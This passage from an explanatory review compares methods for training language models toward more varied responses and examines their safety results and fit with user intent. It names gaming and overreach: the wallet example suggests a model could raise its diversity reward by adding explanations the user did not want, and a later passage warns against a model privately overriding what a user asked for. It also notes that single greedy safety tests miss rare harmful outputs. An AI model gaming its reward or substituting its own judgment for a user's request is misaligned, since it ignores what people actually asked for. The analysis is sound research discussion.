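Samuel and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on OLMo.

| Version | Distinct answers in ten | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 5.57 | 10.4% |
| Full ReDiPO | 7.43 | 8.3% |
| Without the quality filter | 7.21 | 9.2% |
| Without the limit on score differences | 7.18 | 9.6% |
| Without rewriting | 6.64 | 10.0% |
| With randomly selected pairs | 5.76 | 10.4% |

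Almost all the extra variety disappeared when Samuel and colleagues selected pairs at random, so it comes from preferring the less redundant response, not from the filtered data alone. Rewriting also helped. They conclude that the quality filter and the limit on score differences protect safety, but the attack success rates of all these versions differ by at most about two points, which is less than the margin of error. They did not test a version without the safety filter, so its contribution is unknown. The safety filter removed only 1% to 2% of the responses, while the quality filter removed roughly half of the rest.

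The pairs are also less evenly matched than they seem. If the reward model's scores followed the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge would prefer a response with a six-point lead 99.8% of the time, compared with 73% for a one-point lead. On OLMo, a one-point limit still gave 6.93 distinct answers and nearly three-quarters of the full gain in variety. A developer who wants rarity to break only near-ties could therefore use a much narrower margin and keep most of that gain.

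### DDPO and a less careful reward for variety

DDPO, a method for creative writing, gives a training pair more weight when its chosen response differs more from the others. Samuel and colleagues compared it with ReDiPO on Qwen3-4B, using 5,500 prompts from DDPO's training data.

| | Original chat model | DDPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers in ten | 2.56 | 6.83 | 5.88 |
| Attack success | 4.2% | 29.6% | 7.5% |
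| Following exact instructions | 81.7% | 56.6% | 81.7% |

DDPO produced about one more distinct answer in ten, but its model gave harmful answers four times as often as ReDiPO's and seven times as often as the original. Rewarding unusual responses may not be the cause, because the training data also differed. DDPO learned from stories that people had written, while ReDiPO used the models' own filtered responses. DDPO's model also got much worse at following instructions, so it may have lost some of its general training as an assistant. To isolate the effect of weighting by diversity, researchers would have to test both methods on the same filtered responses.

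With these prompts, attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time against the ReDiPO model and 4.2% of the time against the original. The difference is within the margins of error, but it is another reason not to conclude that ReDiPO makes models safer.

### What the safety test could have missed

These results all come from single training runs on models with four to eight billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. Samuel and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, and full training might change a model's behaviour more. They measured safety only with direct requests for harmful content, but a rarity bonus could do harm on innocent prompts. For example, it could lead a model to suggest an unusual and dangerous remedy when someone asks how to treat a burn.

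A more serious limitation is that the model answered each HarmBench request only once, always choosing the most probable next token, whereas the test of variety drew ten random samples per prompt. The safety test therefore covered one highly typical response per request and left out the rare ones that the training was meant to encourage. If a model refused a request 98% of the time and complied 2% of the time, this test would probably record a refusal, although a user who kept asking would probably get a harmful answer.

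A better test would draw many random responses to each of a set of harmful and innocent prompts, and compare how often common and rare responses are unsafe before and after training. The test has to be large, because a developer needs about 30,000 samples with no harmful responses to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. People would also have to check some of the rare responses, since an automatic judge may miss the same unusual harms as the filter used in training.

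## User intent: which requests invite unusual responses

A response can be accurate and safe but still ignore what the user asked for. In the wallet example described earlier, the shopper wanted one suggestion and no reasoning, and the original model's answer, "Amazon", met both conditions. After training with Darling, the model's four answers were Fossil, Coach, and Bellroy twice, each followed by unrequested reasons such as card slots and warranties.

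The choice of shops became more varied, and a leather-goods brand may suit this shopper better than a general retailer, but that would be a gain in quality, not rarity. The model disregarded the request by including explanations. Li and colleagues count these explanations in the model's favour, arguing that the two Bellroy answers are meaningfully different because each gives its own reasons, but they are the same answer to a shopper who has declined to hear the reasons.

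The way a classifier treats those reasons affects the reward. If only the shop counts, each Bellroy answer differs from two of the other three, so its difference score is 2/3. If the reasons count too, the score rises to 1, so a model could increase its reward by half by adding explanations nobody wanted. The example doesn't prove that this happened, because it compares the model before and after Darling, and training on quality alone might have produced the same explanations.

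### What counts as a difference

Jain and colleagues, whose comparison of diversity measures appeared earlier, sort requests into eight kinds and define a meaningful difference for each.

| Kind of request | Example | Meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
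| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method with the same result |
| Practical or design problem | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another solution or method |
| Facts about society and history | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Another plot, tone, form or similar element |
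| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

The wallet request belongs in the last row, where two responses count as the same if they express the same view in different words. A second Bellroy answer should therefore get no credit for giving new reasons. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced Darling's classifier with language-model judges that apply these definitions. The trained model's responses then differed more in the ways that matter for each task. The method could also discourage variety on prompts that call for one answer.

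Sorting requests by kind doesn't capture everything a user wants, however. In another request for advice, a parent asked for just one name for an Indian son, because a choice of names would cause anxiety. Jain and colleagues print two responses, one suggesting Kabir and the other Rohan. Either does what the parent asked, so a model can vary its answer between conversations without disregarding the request. A list of five names would be more varied, but it would be a bad response because the parent asked for only one.

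In the row for facts about society and history, a user asked whether any major country had brought back the death penalty after abolishing it. One response discussed Pakistan and the other discussed American states. These count as different perspectives, but someone who asks once would learn more from a response that covered both.

To find out whether people draw the same distinctions, Jain and colleagues recruited a second group of eleven annotators. The first group had labelled 105 pairs using their own sense of a meaningful difference, and the second labelled the same pairs using the definitions. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions seem to match what people already think.

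Agreement between individual annotators was 90% overall, but only 74% on creative writing. Two of the three language-model judges did worst on creative writing, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.74, both lower than the 0.79 for plain embedding distance. These figures rest on 15 pairs, so the order could easily change. Still, people agree least about which responses are really different in creative writing, where developers have the most reason to want unusual ones.

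### Asking for variety only where it helps

Jain and colleagues also used the eight kinds of request to draw more varied responses from models without retraining them. The model classifies the request, then gets an instruction naming the kind of difference that matters, such as a new method for a mathematics problem or a new tone and structure for a poem. For comparison, they simply asked for different responses or raised the sampling temperature. They collected five responses to each prompt with each method.

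On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and the plain request produced about two different answers per question, at most one of which could be right. With the specific instruction, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to a single answer, though not always the right one, since the questions came from a set chosen to be hard for such models. On mathematics problems, the specific instruction produced two or three distinct methods, while the plain request did not. When the researchers asked for a metaphor involving time, the models used other images instead of their usual rivers, and the responses covered 1.6 to 3.5 times as much area on a map of their embeddings.

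The method depends on the model recognising the kind of request. The three commercial models' labels matched the researchers' 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 46% for Mistral 7B. Newer models probably do better. Mistakes matter most when a model treats a factual question as an invitation to be creative.

### Does variety have to cost quality?

Several experiments described earlier found that responses became worse as they became more varied. Jain and colleagues suspect that this trade-off comes partly from poor measurement. GPT-4o showed a large trade-off when they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a reward model's score, but almost none when they used the task-specific definitions of difference and a task-specific measure of quality. With the task-specific measures, the trade-off was also small for the other models, though more noticeable for the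 open ones.

For the new measure of quality, a language model wrote a checklist of up to five yes-or-no questions for each prompt. It then scored each response from 1 to 5, with 5 for meeting every criterion. One checklist for a four-line love poem covered whether the response was a poem, was about love and had exactly four lines, so a badly written poem could score 5. A measure this coarse will miss many losses of quality. The comparison also changed both measures at once, so it doesn't show which change removed the trade-off.

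One clear advantage of checklists over a general reward model is that they can include the user's own conditions. A checklist for the wallet request could require the response to name one shop and leave out the reasoning, and all four of Darling's answers would fail. Checklists are therefore better for catching responses that ignore a request than for showing that two responses are equally good.

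### One request with several demands

Dhingra starts from the purpose of a response instead of the kind of request, and distinguishes four contexts in which people judge variation differently.

| Context | Aim | How people judge variation |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and sound reasoning | As error |
| Interactional | Usefulness and engagement | Mostly as creativity |
| Societal | Fair representation of groups and cultures | As a merit, since uniform responses leave people out |
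| Safety | Reliably safe behaviour | As a failure |

The two schemes mostly agree but differ on mathematics. Dhingra sees varied reasoning mainly as a source of mistakes, while Jain and colleagues consider a second method useful. The majority-vote experiments described earlier support Jain and colleagues' view.

A single request can fall into several contexts. A good answer to the earlier question about chronic pain needs accurate facts and a wide range of treatments, and for safety it must always leave out dangerous doses. Dhingra's framework has no rule for resolving conflicts between such requirements, but here they apply to different parts of the response, so a model can meet all three.

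This user needs variety within one response, and a reward that compares whole responses can work against that. Suppose seven of eight responses cover every reasonable treatment and the eighth leaves out physiotherapy. If a classifier labels the eighth as different because of the omission, each complete response has a difference score of 1/7, since it differs from one of the other seven, while the incomplete one scores 1. Under Darling, the incomplete response would receive a higher reward unless its quality score were less than a seventh of the others'.

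Sometimes the wishes of people other than the user also count. Dhingra notes that businesses usually want a chatbot to give the same answer to the same question, and treat inconsistent answers as a failure to comply with their rules. A company that runs a help desk may therefore have good reason to want no variety, even in harmless replies.

### Who gains from variety

Suppose one model compares time to a river 90% of the time and to a glacier 10% of the time, while another chooses evenly among ten equally good metaphors. Someone who asks once gets one good metaphor from either model. Someone who asks in five separate conversations gets an average of 1.4 different metaphors from the first model and 4.1 from the second. The second model's variety benefits people who compare drafts and groups whose members ask separately and then pool their ideas.

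NoveltyBench showed that leading models can vary their answers well when the earlier ones stay in the conversation, so even some people who ask repeatedly don't need a model trained for variety. That training helps most when the model has no access to its earlier answers.

Other people ask twice to check an answer. A patient who gets two different recommendations in two days may reasonably trust neither. Dhingra similarly argues that conversations should differ between users but stay consistent with each user's stated preferences.

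Recommender systems, which choose films, songs or products for people, serve the same users repeatedly. Researchers call a suggestion *serendipitous* if it is both unexpected and welcome. According to Dhingra, recommendations depend mainly on matching a person's known tastes, but matching them too closely can narrow what the person sees, an effect known as a *filter bubble*. Dhingra concludes that these systems should mix some novel options with the familiar ones.

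This supports giving a returning user something new now and then, but newness has to be judged against that user's own history, since a film the system seldom recommends may be one the user saw last week. A page of recommendations also shows many items at once, so users can easily skip an unwelcome one, whereas a chatbot may offer only one suggestion. And a narrow range of suggestions doesn't by itself show that anyone is dissatisfied, since some people are happy with more of what they already like. To learn whether unusual responses satisfy users, a developer would have to see which ones people choose and whether they're still glad of the choice later, rather than just count distinct responses.

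### Leaving the choice to the user

A developer who doesn't know whether a user wants something unusual can let the user decide. The simplest way is to put several options in one response, as Verbalized Sampling does. In Jain and colleagues' tests on open-ended requests, asking for five responses at once with a task-specific instruction gave the most variety for three of the five models. On mathematics problems, asking for several solutions at once gave the best accuracy for every model except Mistral. This makes the response longer, which would suit someone planning a party but not the shopper or the anxious parent.

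Asking again takes extra effort only when the user wants an alternative. For Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, it produced about as much variety on open-ended requests as asking for all the responses at once. It works less well when a user asks for a metaphor and doesn't realise that the first one is very common, because they see no reason to ask for another.

A clarifying question is worth the delay when the answer depends on something only the user knows, as with the job abroad and the ageing father. Asking one before answering a riddle would just be a nuisance. Sometimes a complete answer is quicker than a question. Dhingra mentions a user who asks who was president of the United States in 2025. The AI can answer in one sentence that Joe Biden was president until 20 January and Donald Trump was afterwards.

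A setting for unusualness would let users state their preference once instead of in every request. Sampling temperature is a crude version, because it affects facts as well as ideas. The optional numbered roles in *Forty Shades of Blue* are closer to such a setting. A setting would also let each user decide how much quality to give up for rarity, so a developer would no longer have to pick one weight for everybody.

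Jain and colleagues tested listing several responses and asking again, but measured the responses and not what users thought of them. A useful experiment would give people all four options for their own requests and record which they use, how long they take and whether they keep the result.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec implies

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around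 Five Core Values* (2026). The company also retired most of its detailed style guidance because it wants style to adapt to people's preferences.

Under these principles, the right response to the wallet request names one shop without explanation, but the request doesn't determine which shop. Newsroom America describes a new part of the Spec on using context, such as the conversation so far and stored memories, as evidence of what a person wants. If the shopper has said they avoid Amazon, that is a reason to name Bellroy. How rarely the model names Bellroy to other people is not evidence of what this shopper wants.

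A model that guesses at unstated wishes can also go too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises purely literal obedience but also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model would be doing this if it swapped a requested conventional wedding poem for an experimental one, on the theory that the couple will be grateful later. But OpenAI does want its models to consider how users might respond to information they lack. A model could write the river metaphor, mention that it's a very common choice and offer a less familiar one. The user then has a reason to ask for something else, but is free to ignore the suggestion.

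The Spec also bears on the collective argument for variety. In a March 2026 post on its approach to the Spec, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue this goal autonomously. A model following this approach would not refuse to write someone a standard cover letter to make the world's cover letters more varied. OpenAI could still train for variety where requests leave the answer open, since sending some shoppers to Bellroy and others to Amazon overrides nobody's instructions.

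It is uncertain how far OpenAI's models will behave this way. The company acknowledges that they don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A poem request that doesn't mention originality may well be one of those difficult cases.

When a user asks for something unusual, a faithful response has to be unusual. If a speaker wants an image of time that the audience won't have heard before, a river metaphor fails the request however well the model writes it. Rarity is then part of what makes the response helpful, so a developer doesn't need a separate reward for it. The response needs to be rare compared with what the audience has heard, not with what the model usually writes. If models keep answering "durian" when asked for an unusual fruit, that answer is common among model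 responses but may still be what the user wanted.
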